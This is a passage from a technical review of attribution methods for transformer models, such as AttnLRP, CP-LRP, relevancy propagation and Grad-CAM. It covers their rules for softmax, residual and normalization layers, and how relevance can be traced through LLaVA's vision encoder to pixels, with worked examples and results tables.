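AttnLRP separates the bus from the sky more sharply, with a ratio of about 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, but the scores of the input tokens no longer add up to the logit.

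Adding the same constant to both scores also changes their individual relevances, even though it doesn't change the softmax weights or the model's output. Adding 1 makes the scores 3 and 2, and the relevances become 0.265 for the bus and −0.177 for the sky. Subtracting 2 from the original scores makes them 0 and −1, and the relevances become 0 for the bus and +0.088 for the sky, which reverses their order. The two relevances add up to 0.088 in every case.

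This happens because the rule measures each score from zero, and zero has no special meaning for a softmax. Removing a token from attention requires a score of minus infinity. We therefore shouldn't use the scores' relevance to decide which token received the most attention from the head.

The effect on the final map depends on where the extra 1 came from. If it is a fixed bias added to the scores, the ε-rule removes its effect in the next step. The bus keeps two thirds of 0.265, which is 0.177 again, and the sky keeps half of −0.177, which is −0.088. If the extra 1 instead comes from a feature that the bus and sky vectors share, such as a direction common to all visual tokens, no bias absorbs its share of the relevance, and the map changes although the attention weights did not.

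Achtibat and colleagues considered two ways of preserving total relevance at the softmax. One spreads the bias term's share equally over the scores, and the other passes each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next rule then divides by that zero. On LLaMa 2-7b, a text model, these rules produced relevances of up to about $10^{15}$, compared with at most about 4 for CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

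Descriptions of the two variants sometimes confuse them. In the related-work section of the GLIMPSE paper, Shen writes that AttnLRP detaches the softmax and propagates relevance only through the values, but that is how CP-LRP works. AttnLRP's softmax rule exists so that relevance can reach the queries and keys. Anyone who implemented Shen's description would be testing the older CP-LRP under AttnLRP's name. The confusion is understandable, since Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

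### AttnLRP's results on text

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on three language models in 2024. They used LLaMa 2-7b to classify film reviews from IMDB and to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. For each text, they replaced tokens with zeros, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two logit curves. A larger area means the method better separated important tokens from unimportant ones.

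The Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL columns show results on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. The first number in each column is how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the passage, and the second is the IoU between the positively scored tokens and that answer.

| Method | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
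| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% / 0.09 | 3% / 0.08 |
| Input×gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% / 0.35 | 60% / 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | −0.82 | 2.01 | 82% / 0.72 | 81% / 0.70 |
| Relevancy propagation | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% / 0.40 | 94% / 0.53 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% / 0.40 | 91% / 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% / 0.72 | 94% / 0.84 |

AttnLRP scores highest in both LLaMa 2 tests, and its lead is much larger than the standard errors. Relevancy propagation comes second on Wikipedia, clearly ahead of CP-LRP, and shows no sign of the collapse that Shen found in a 64-layer decoder. LLaMa 2-7b has 32 layers, which is consistent with depth contributing to the collapse.

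The SQuAD results measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. On Flan-T5, relevancy propagation ties with AttnLRP at picking the top token, but its map includes much more of the surrounding text. The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is largest on Mixtral, at 96% to 50%. In one example, where the question was which country Normandy is in, AttnLRP scored "France" highest, while CP-LRP gave the top score to "Normandy".

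Only part of AttnLRP's advantage comes from attention. LLaMa 2 has gated feed-forward blocks, in which one set of values is multiplied by another:

$$\text{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x$$

This is another product of two variables, and AttnLRP halves the relevance here too. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such blocks, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP themselves by treating the gate, $\text{SiLU}(W_1x)$, as a constant. They then replaced CP-LRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

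| Rules | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Also in gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Also in the routing between experts | | | 96% |

The attention rules account for about half of the gain on LLaMa 2. With those rules alone, the Wikipedia score is 9.49, slightly below relevancy propagation's 9.79. Mixtral also uses a softmax to route each token to a few specialized feed-forward networks, its "experts", and the rule for that step accounts for a large part of its improvement. These results are relevant to LLaVA because Vicuna descends from LLaMA and has the same gated blocks, but no routing. An implementation for LLaVA that changes only the attention rules would probably lose much of the benefit.

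### The leave-one-out critique

A direct way to measure what a token contributes is to remove it and run the model again. The leave-one-out score of input i is

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f$ is the explained score and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without i. This takes one run per token, so a cheap approximation would be useful. In October 2025, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, argued that AttnLRP is a poor one.

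Their theoretical objection concerns the equal split. Take $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A network could compute this in two ways:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance if it computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out score, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP explains the two networks differently even though they always give the same output. This violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation, even if their code groups the operations differently.

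The objection is correct, but it is less serious than it sounds for ordinary transformers, because the softmax between the query-key product and the multiplication by the values prevents regrouping the two. You et al. acknowledge this and tested the effect on small networks without a softmax, trained to recognize handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two groupings had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but almost none with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both groupings, but these were evidently inaccurate by the leave-one-out standard, with a correlation of −0.37.

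Their second objection is to the softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current scores to estimate the effect of removing a token. When several scores are large and similar, the effect of small changes may not predict what happens if one of them is removed. They also argue that uniform attention is the default, so no input should get credit for it. AttnLRP's bias term partly handles this case, because the rule passes no relevance back to the scores when they are all zero.

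To test the softmax rule, You and colleagues used BERT-base, a 12-layer text model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. SST contains short reviews and IMDB long ones. The "gap" columns show the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, much as in the LLaMa 2 tests. Higher values are better throughout.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, gap |
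|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on short reviews, but on long ones the difference is only 0.01. The removal tests are also inconclusive, since AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB.

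Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP variants in the removal tests, and on IMDB its gap is less than half of theirs. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word alone changes the model's output little, so both get low scores, even though removing both would change it a lot. The same could happen in a photograph where dozens of patches show red paint. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that a map is wrong.

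The result also depends on how a token is removed. You et al. masked it so that no position could attend to it. In the two-patch example, masking the sky sends all the attention to the bus and raises the head's output from 1.40 to 1.64. The sky's leave-one-out score is therefore −0.24, and the bus's is 0.66. AttnLRP's scores of 0.06 and 0.69 are closer to these than CP-LRP's 0.20 and 1.20. But if we set the sky's value to zero and keep the attention weights, the output falls by exactly 0.20, which matches CP-LRP's score. Although masking favors AttnLRP in this example, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on average for BERT on SST, so the masking alone can't explain that result.

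You and your colleagues rescaled every map to sum to 1 before computing correlations, which might have contributed to it. If the code divides signed scores by their total, a negative total reverses the sign of every score in the map, and therefore the sign of its correlation. This could affect AttnLRP more, because the softmax absorbs some of the relevance, so the map's total is less closely tied to the logit.

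They also tried skipping the softmax in some layers and keeping AttnLRP's rule in the others. On SST, skipping it from layer 3 onward gave a correlation of 0.53 and a gap of 0.95, better than either method alone. They conclude that AttnLRP's rule does the most harm in middle and late layers. The IMDB results fit this less well, since skipping the softmax in only the last three layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, while skipping it in the first seven raised the correlation to 0.30. A mixture may be worth trying, but the best layers in which to skip the softmax seem to depend on the task.

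AttnLRP's developers do not appear to have published a reply. The critique covers BERT and a toy network, so it does not show how the two variants compare with leave-one-out in a large decoder.

### Does AttnLRP stay ahead on other models?

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* appeared eight months before the critique and tested both variants on grammar. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb's form depends on "keys", while "cabinet" is a decoy. The researchers collected over 28,000 such sentences from Wikipedia and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, in percent:

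| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| ALTI-Logit | | | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Input×gradient | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
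| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit, which Javier Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023, adds up each block's contribution to the logit. Like CP-LRP, it treats attention weights as constants.

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but loses to it on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit is best. Two of the researchers behind this comparison, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, had helped develop AttnLRP, which makes the unfavourable GPT-2 result more credible. The researchers could not explain why the ranking changes. Gated feed-forward blocks, which Llama 3 has and GPT-2 lacks, don't fully explain it, because AttnLRP also wins on BERT, which lacks them too.

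On BERT, too, the better method depended on the test. AttnLRP was better at finding the subject, whereas CP-LRP was closer to leave-one-out on short film reviews. Grammar is a fairly good test because the subject determines the verb's form, and the researchers used only sentences that the model got right. It can still penalize a faithful map, as any overlap test can.

Two studies found smaller differences. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses attribution to investigate why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, concludes that the two variants "perform comparably" for that purpose, though AttnLRP's scores were slightly more concentrated on a few tokens. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of transformers that process gene activity, AttnLRP's rule gave more faithful scores in two of three comparisons, and the rule that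 holds attention constant did so in the third.

The LLaMa 2 and Llama 3 results are the closest evidence for LLaVA's decoder, and they all favour AttnLRP. However, they come from text, and a sentence or passage has far fewer redundant parts than the 576 patches of a photograph. CP-LRP differs from AttnLRP in only a few rules, so computing both maps is worthwhile. If they assign the bus different relevance, covering it in the photograph and checking how the answer changes can help decide between them.

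## What happens at residual connections and normalization layers?

Besides attention, a backward pass from the logits through the 32 blocks of LLaVA-1.5-7B goes through 64 additions to the residual stream and 65 normalization layers, counting the last one before the logits. The three families of methods treat the additions quite differently. Normalization only rescales a vector, but it makes input×gradient scores cancel to zero.

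### Three treatments of the skip path

Let $x$ be the vector that enters a block at one position and $F(x)$ what the block adds there, so the result is $y=x+F(x)$. The gradient that returns to $x$ from this position is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}+\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}$$

The gradient at a residual block's input is the sum of two terms. One comes back along the skip path unchanged, and the other comes back through the block. Grad-CAM uses this sum, so it needs no special rule for residual connections. However, it matters whether the features are the block's own output or the vector after the addition, because only the vector after the addition includes what all earlier blocks added.

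Relevancy propagation represents the skip path by the identity matrix, which gives it a weight of 1 regardless of the size of the vector it carries. Suppose attention adds a vector from visual token v1 to visual token v2, and the method gives that step a weight of 0.3. The map then attributes v2 mostly to its own patch, even if the added vector is ten times as long as the one v2 already had. The row rescaling that Chefer and colleagues use for cross-attention also fixes the ratio in advance, though at a different value.

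Leaving out the identity matrix gave worse results in their LXMERT test. You et al. print the rollout formula without this matrix, although the original method includes it. If their code follows the formula, the missing residual connection may partly explain rollout's weak scores in their comparison with leave-one-out.

LRP divides the relevance of each entry of $y$ between the skip path and the block in proportion to the actual values they contributed to that entry.

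### When a block opposes the residual stream

Suppose one entry of the stream at the predicting position is 5, the block adds −4, and the resulting 1 has a relevance of 1. The ε-rule, with a negligible ε, gives

$$R_{\text{skip}}=\frac{5}{5-4}\times1=5,\qquad R_{\text{block}}=\frac{-4}{5-4}\times1=-4$$

The total is still 1, but the sizes add up to 9. Conservation therefore doesn't keep individual scores small.

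These large scores may be correct. If everything after the addition is linear, removing the block's output would raise the entry from 1 to 5 and the logit by 4, which matches the block's score of −4. The inflation also doesn't multiply from block to block. Each unit of the stream has a relevance of 1 before and after the split, so if the 5 came from 9 and −4 in the block below, their scores would be 9 and −4.

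As in linear layers, relevance scores can become very large when a sum is near zero but has received substantial relevance. If the skip connection carries 5 and the block adds −4.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 500 for the skip connection and −499 for the block. A stabilizer large enough to shrink these scores would absorb much of the relevance.

Chefer and colleagues found that, in their 2020 method, relevance scores at skip connections "may explode" even though their sum stays constant. The addition may not be the only cause, because according to Achtibat and colleagues, the method also passes relevance straight through the softmax, which can assign relevance to values of zero. An operation that returns zero for a zero input avoids this problem, provided the rules for later operations assign no relevance to its zero outputs.

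### Splitting by size

Chefer and colleagues handled the explosion by rescaling each branch in proportion to the absolute value of its total relevance. In the example, the totals of 5 and −4 become 5/9 and 4/9, so neither can exceed the incoming relevance.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, tested two similar splits on a convolutional network with skip connections. One gives each branch half. The other compares the absolute values of the two branches separately for each entry:

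$$R_{\text{skip}}=\frac{|x|}{|x|+|F(x)|}R,\qquad R_{\text{block}}=\frac{|F(x)|}{|x|+|F(x)|}R$$

The example comes out very differently under each treatment. For relevancy propagation, the table assumes that the −4 came from one attention head reading one token:

| Treatment | Skip path (5) | Block (−4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value times gradient, or ε-rule | 5 | −4 |
| Relevancy propagation | 1 | 0 |
| Half each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
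| By absolute value | 0.56 | 0.44 |

At the predicting position, image information can arrive only through attention, so an attention block's score directly affects the heat map. If the block brings in information from the shop front that lowers the logit for "Red", the ε-rule gives the block a negative score. Splitting by absolute value gives it a positive score instead, so evidence against "Red" appears as support for it.

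Otsuki and colleagues compared the splits on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, scoring each by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. Splitting by absolute value scored 0.545, splitting equally scored 0.517, and sending no relevance through unchanged skip paths scored 0.510. These differences are small compared with the effect of rounding the heat map to eight levels, a post-processing step that raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in a separate test. The ablation didn't include the signed split, so it doesn't show whether discarding the sign helps.

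Their method has not been tested on a transformer, where splitting relevance equally at each residual addition would favour late layers even more strongly than GLIMPSE's depth prior does. The last addition would give half of the relevance to the final feed-forward block, the one before it would give a quarter to the final attention block, and so on. The last five layers, with two additions each, would together receive 99.9% of the relevance at the predicting position, whatever they contributed.

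Splitting by absolute value has a milder form of the same problem, because the result depends on how the terms are grouped. Take a stream of 5 to which attention adds −4 and the feed-forward block then adds 1, for a total of 2:

| Split of a relevance of 2 | Stream (5) | Attention (−4) | Feed-forward (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute value, one addition at a time | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| By absolute value, all at once | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
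| Signed, either way | 5 | −4 | 1 |

The signed split is therefore the better default for a decoder, even though it produces larger values. Otsuki and colleagues write that earlier work on transformers ignored residual connections when propagating relevance. That work stated no separate rule for them, but it computed LRP with a modified gradient, and a gradient already produces the signed split at every addition.

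### Why input×gradient cancels at a normalization layer

If every entry of a vector doubles, the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by doubles too, so the output stays the same. The tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes a negligible difference. For any score $f$ computed from the normalized vector, and any positive number $c$,

$$f(cx)=f(x)$$

The right side does not depend on $c$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $c$ must be zero. At $c=1$, the chain rule gives

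$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0$$

The left side is the sum of the input×gradient scores. It is zero for every vector and every choice of $f$.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and then applies learned weights, which this example omits. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}\approx3.536$, so the first output is 3/3.536 ≈ 0.849. The gradient of that output is 0.181 with respect to the first entry and −0.136 with respect to the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.543 and −0.543. Raising the first entry by a small percentage increases the output, while raising the second by the same percentage reduces the output by an equal amount because it increases the divisor.

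The logit for "Red" is computed from the normalized final vector at the predicting position, so every route from the image passes through this cancellation. Before normalization, that vector is the sum of the position's original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks there. The input×gradient scores of these terms add up to zero, even if the logit is 18. Other nonlinear layers closer to the input can change the total again, but it no longer has a fixed relation to the logit.

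A patch can also disappear from the map altogether. Suppose the vector (3, 4) consists of two equal contributions of (1.5, 2), each read from a different patch of the red bus. Either patch could vanish without changing the normalized vector, so both get a score of zero:

$$1.5\times0.181-2\times0.136\approx0$$

This is correct for each patch alone but misleading for the pair, because the two together supply the whole vector. Relevancy propagation has the same weakness because the gradients that weight its attention maps also pass through the final normalization. In this example, it would leave out both patches.

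### A further trap for Grad-CAM

Using the input to the last block avoids the zero gradients that visual tokens have after its attention step. But multiplying a visual token's vector by its gradient and summing the products still gives zero. The predicting position receives the token only after normalization, so rescaling the vector doesn't change the output. The map is therefore blank for every photograph, apart from rounding errors.

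Removing negative products before summing hides this problem. The map then looks informative, but each score is the sum of only the positive products, which the negative ones would have cancelled. Standard Grad-CAM usually avoids exact cancellation because it averages the gradient over all visual tokens.

In earlier blocks, the total need not be zero, because the skip path carries the visual token into later blocks. But the total still omits that token's effect on other positions within the chosen block. Taking the vectors just after the normalization avoids the cancellation, so that point is a better place to apply Grad-CAM in a decoder than the raw stream.

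### Treating the scale as constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, the paper behind CP-LRP, identified this cancellation in LayerNorm. For input×gradient they derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\text{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where ε is the small constant inside LayerNorm, not LRP's stabilizer. Achtibat and colleagues restate the result in terms of a linearization, which approximates a function by its slope times the input plus a constant, or bias term. At the actual input, the slope part sums to almost nothing, so the bias term has to account for the output. They say it absorbs 99% of the relevance when the variance is 1 and ε is $10^{-6}$. With those values the formula actually gives 99.9999%.

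Although the total vanishes, the individual scores of 0.543 and −0.543 remain, so input×gradient produces a speckled map instead of an empty one.

Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. The first output is then simply the first input divided by 3.536, so all of the 0.849 goes to the first entry. An older LRP method, published by Elena Voita and colleagues in 2021, keeps the linearization and shares its bias term equally:

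| Treatment of the first output, 0.849 | First entry (3) | Second entry (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Bias term shared equally | 0.967 | −0.119 | 0.849 |
| Divisor treated as constant | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |

Sharing the bias restores the total, but it risks the same division by zero as at the softmax.

Holding the divisor constant gives each of the two bus patches a score of 1.5/3.536 ≈ 0.424. The two scores add up to the full output, as they should.

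AttnLRP uses the same treatment but derives it differently. Achtibat and colleagues linearize the normalization at a vector of zeros instead of at the actual input. An output entry is $x_j/g(x)$, where $g$ is the divisor, and its derivative with respect to a different entry $x_i$ contains $x_j$ as a factor. At zero that derivative disappears, so each output depends only on its own input. Adding the bias term to the only remaining input gives the identity rule:

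$$R(x_i)=R(y_i)$$

This explains why the relevance stays with its own entry, but the approximation behind it is very poor. At zero, the formula gives a slope of 1/ε, which is a million for ε = $10^{-6}$, so it would describe the output of 0.849 as 3,000,000 plus a bias term of nearly −3,000,000. The derivation gives a formal reason for the rule, but the main reasons to use it are conservation and test results.

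LayerNorm needs an additional step because it also subtracts the mean. The vector (3, 4) has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first output is −1. If the divisor is treated as constant, the ε-rule splits this output into 3 for the first entry and −4 for the second. If both inputs were 100 higher, the output would still be −1, but the scores would be 103 and −104. This inflation cancels when the scores are summed over a token's entries, but not if the negative scores are dropped first. Vicuna's RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, so this problem doesn't arise in the decoder. RMSNorm also has no learned bias to receive part of the relevance, whereas LayerNorm usually does.

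In their formula for mean subtraction, Ali and colleagues define $N$ as the number of tokens, which could mislead an implementer because a transformer's LayerNorm averages over the entries of one token's vector. Their suggested implementation avoids the mistake because it keeps the model's own normalization code and only stops the gradient at the divisor.

### What a constant scale leaves out

If the second entry of (3, 4) rises to 40, the first output falls from 0.849 to 0.106. The identity rule assigns all of that 0.106 to the first entry and nothing to the second, although the second entry is the reason the output is so small. Input×gradient gives the second entry a negative score, −0.105, but this greatly underestimates its effect, since removing the entry would raise the output from 0.106 to 1.414.

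The final normalization can reduce the model's confidence in this way. With the earlier logits of 18 for "red" and 15 for "blue", a patch of glare might add a large component to the final vector that affects neither logit directly. If this doubles the divisor, the logits fall to 9 and 7.5, and "red" goes from about 20 times as probable as "blue" to about 4.5 times. LRP would give the glare no relevance for this effect, even though covering the glare would make the model much more confident.

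*LibraGrad* (2024), a method that modifies gradients for vision transformers, also holds LayerNorm's divisor constant, on the grounds that ordinary gradients send "counterproductive negative signals" to the divisor. This is reasonable for dividing up a logit, since those signals cancel the positive scores. But they also describe a real effect of small changes to the input, so whether to hold the divisor constant depends on what one wants to explain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* similarly distinguishes methods that divide up the logit, which need simplifications of this kind, from plain gradients, which avoid them but describe the logit's sensitivity instead of its value.

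### How much the normalization rule matters

Ali and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately on text classifiers. In one test, they started with a text of placeholder tokens, restored the most relevant words first, and measured the area under the curve for the probability of the correct class. In another, they removed the least relevant words first and measured the squared change in the logits. The table shows the results for film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB.

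| Method | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | IMDB, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, removing (lower is better) | IMDB, removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Relevancy propagation | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Input×gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Constant normalization scale only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
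| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

In the word-restoring test on SST-2, the normalization rule alone produces 0.060 of the total 0.061 improvement. The attention rule alone adds only 0.008, and on IMDB it makes the restoring score slightly worse. Combining the two rules helps more clearly in the removal tests. On all nine datasets in the paper, the normalization rule alone beats the attention rule alone on both measures.

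The researchers also checked whether the relevance scores add up to the model's output, a property called conservation. The sum of the CP-LRP scores followed the output closely, with small deviations that they attribute to biases in linear layers. For input×gradient on a model that recognized handwritten digits, the sum tended to fall as the output rose. Such a map can still rank the inputs usefully, but its scores are not shares of the output.

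The evidence for images is weaker. The study's only image task used handwritten digits, divided into small regions and given to a graph transformer. There, holding the normalization scale constant raised the restoring score only from 0.942 to 0.947.

Achtibat and colleagues say their experiments support the identity rule, but they never tested LLaMa 2 without it. Their ablation changed only other rules, since CP-LRP and AttnLRP handle normalization the same way. The case for using the rule in LLaVA therefore depends on the cancellation argument and results from other kinds of transformers. A deletion test on LLaVA with and without a constant divisor would be an easy way to check whether the rule helps there.

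### What each method accounts for

The table compares the methods as applied to a decoder like LLaVA's. The Grad-CAM column covers the version that uses visual token vectors. "Gradient" means the method accounts for a component only through its effect under small changes.

| Component | Grad-CAM | Relevancy propagation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Approximated: gradient | Approximated: gradient | Modelled: receive all the relevance | Modelled: receive half |
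| Queries, keys and softmax | Approximated: gradient | Approximated: uses the weights, gives queries no credit | Ignored: weights constant | Approximated: softmax absorbs some relevance |
| Feed-forward blocks | Approximated: gradient | Approximated: gradient only, no update to the map | Approximated: gate constant | Approximated: gate receives half |
| Residual connections | Modelled: gradients add | Approximated: skip path always has weight 1 | Modelled: signed contributions | Modelled: signed contributions |
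| Normalization | Approximated: gradient, with cancellation | Approximated: gradient, with cancellation | Approximated: scale constant | Approximated: scale constant |

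## Can relevance be carried through the vision encoder to pixels?

Everything in that table happens inside the decoder. A backward pass through it reaches the visual tokens, and most methods stop there. For example, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) defines its scores over image and prompt tokens, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) computes integrated gradients at the first decoder block. To reach the pixels, relevance has to go back through the projector and the vision encoder, where attention mixed the patches before they reached the decoder.

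### When a token's score belongs to another patch

Because of this mixing, the vector in a sky cell may contain information about the bus below it. If the decoder uses that vector to identify the bus's colour, a decoder map correctly gives the sky's token a high score, but drawing that score on the sky is misleading. Neo and colleagues' token-replacement experiments suggest that most information about an object stays within about one cell of it, so transfers over longer distances are probably uncommon.

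In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues described vision transformers that use a few background patches as "registers" to store information about the whole image. The tokens for these patches have unusually large norms. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, mention registers as one reason a strongly attended token may be irrelevant to the question. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports irrelevant visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 that receive attention from every text token, always at the same positions in the grid. *PixelWorld* (2025) reports that blank patches sometimes get disproportionate attention in Qwen2-VL-7B.

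A token that draws attention but contributes nothing is a minor problem for gradient-weighted methods, because its value vector barely affects the logit. A register is harder to handle, because its score may be correct even though its own patch did not supply the information.

Zhang and colleagues divide each attention map by the map for a generic request to describe the image. This removes cells that are bright whatever the question, but it would also remove a register that the answer depended on. Large norms can distort other heat maps too, including those that apply the logit lens to visual tokens. To keep large vectors from dominating, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares only the direction of a visual token's final vector with the output weights for a word. However, the final vectors at visual positions cannot affect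 later tokens, so the map shows what each visual token represents rather than what it contributed.

Replacing tokens is the fairer test for a map that stops at the visual tokens, while covering pixels suits a map that continues to the photograph. If the sky's token carries the bus's colour, a correct decoder map will highlight that token. Covering the sky in the photograph may still change nothing, because the encoder can store the colour in another token, and the map will then look wrong. Replacing the sky's token after the encoder has run would change the answer and confirm the map.

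### From the visual tokens back to the photograph

In LLaVA-1.5, carrying relevance back through the projector is easy because it stays in the same grid cell. In the encoder blocks, attention can move it to other patches. Before the first block, a linear layer called the patch embedding turns each patch's 14 × 14 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, into a vector. The vector's relevance has to be divided among those 588 values.

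| Going backward | Grad-CAM on visual tokens, decoder-only relevancy | Relevancy propagation with the encoder | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | Stop before it and enlarge the map | Nothing to do | ε-rule for linear layers, identity rule for the activation |
| Encoder blocks | | Multiply by the encoder's own relevancy matrix | Rules for attention, residual connections, normalization and linear layers |
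| Patch embedding | | Stop with one score per patch and enlarge the map | Share relevance among pixels, position embedding and bias |
| Pixels | | | One score per colour value, usually summed for each pixel |

For relevancy propagation, the extension takes one matrix product. Let $r_i$ be the decoder's score for visual token i, and let $R^{\text{enc}}$ be the matrix that the usual update produces in the encoder, using gradients of the same answer token's logit. Patch j then gets

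$$s_j=\sum_i r_i\,R^{\text{enc}}_{ij}$$

Suppose the decoder gives the bus token 0.2 and the sky token 0.5. In the encoder, the sky token read from the bus patch with a gradient-weighted attention of 0.3, and 80% of what the decoder used from the sky token came from the bus. If the bus token contains only its own patch, the scores are:

| | Bus patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the visual tokens | 0.20 | 0.50 |
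| Relevancy propagation through the encoder | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LRP through the encoder | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Relevancy propagation adds 0.15 to the bus but leaves the sky at 0.5, because it always gives the skip path a weight of 1. It can therefore add relevance to the true source of a register's content, but it can't remove relevance from the register's patch. LRP can do both if its rules divide the vector correctly.

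The encoder's matrix also has a column for [CLS]. LLaVA-1.5 does not pass this token to the decoder, but patch tokens can attend to it inside the encoder. The starting vector for [CLS] is the same for every image, so relevance that ends there cannot be assigned to any pixel.

Other projectors need more work. When a model merges a 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token, enlarging the map spreads the score evenly over the four patches, while LRP can divide it according to what each contributed. InstructBLIP has a transformer between its encoder and decoder, with learned query tokens that attend to all patches, so its visual tokens don't correspond to grid positions. Zhang and colleagues handle this model by multiplying the answer's attention to each token by that token's attention to the patches, weighting both by gradients. Their map reaches the encoder's output but doesn't account for how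 the encoder mixes information between patches.

### Why the encoder gets a different rule

Achtibat and colleagues found that LRP maps for language models were sparse and free of visible noise, while maps for vision transformers were speckled. They attribute the speckling to gradient shattering and suggest, without testing this, that language models may be more robust because text is discrete. An assistant's decoder reads hundreds of continuous image vectors along with the text, so its maps might be noisy too, but this is unclear.

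Their remedy for vision transformers is the γ-rule, an existing LRP rule for linear layers. When the output $y_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}$ is positive, the share of input i is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_iw_{ij}+\gamma\,(x_iw_{ij})^+}{y_j+\gamma\sum_k (x_kw_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. When the output is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. Take contributions of 3 and −2.9 again, which leave an output of 0.1 with a relevance of 1:

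| γ | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ε-rule with a negligible ε) | 30 | −29 |
| 0.05 | 12.6 | −11.6 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | −3.4 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 |

The shares sum to 1 in every row, so the γ-rule, unlike a larger ε, shrinks these scores without losing relevance. However, a large γ hides evidence against the answer. When γ is infinite, an input that lowered a positive output gets no score.

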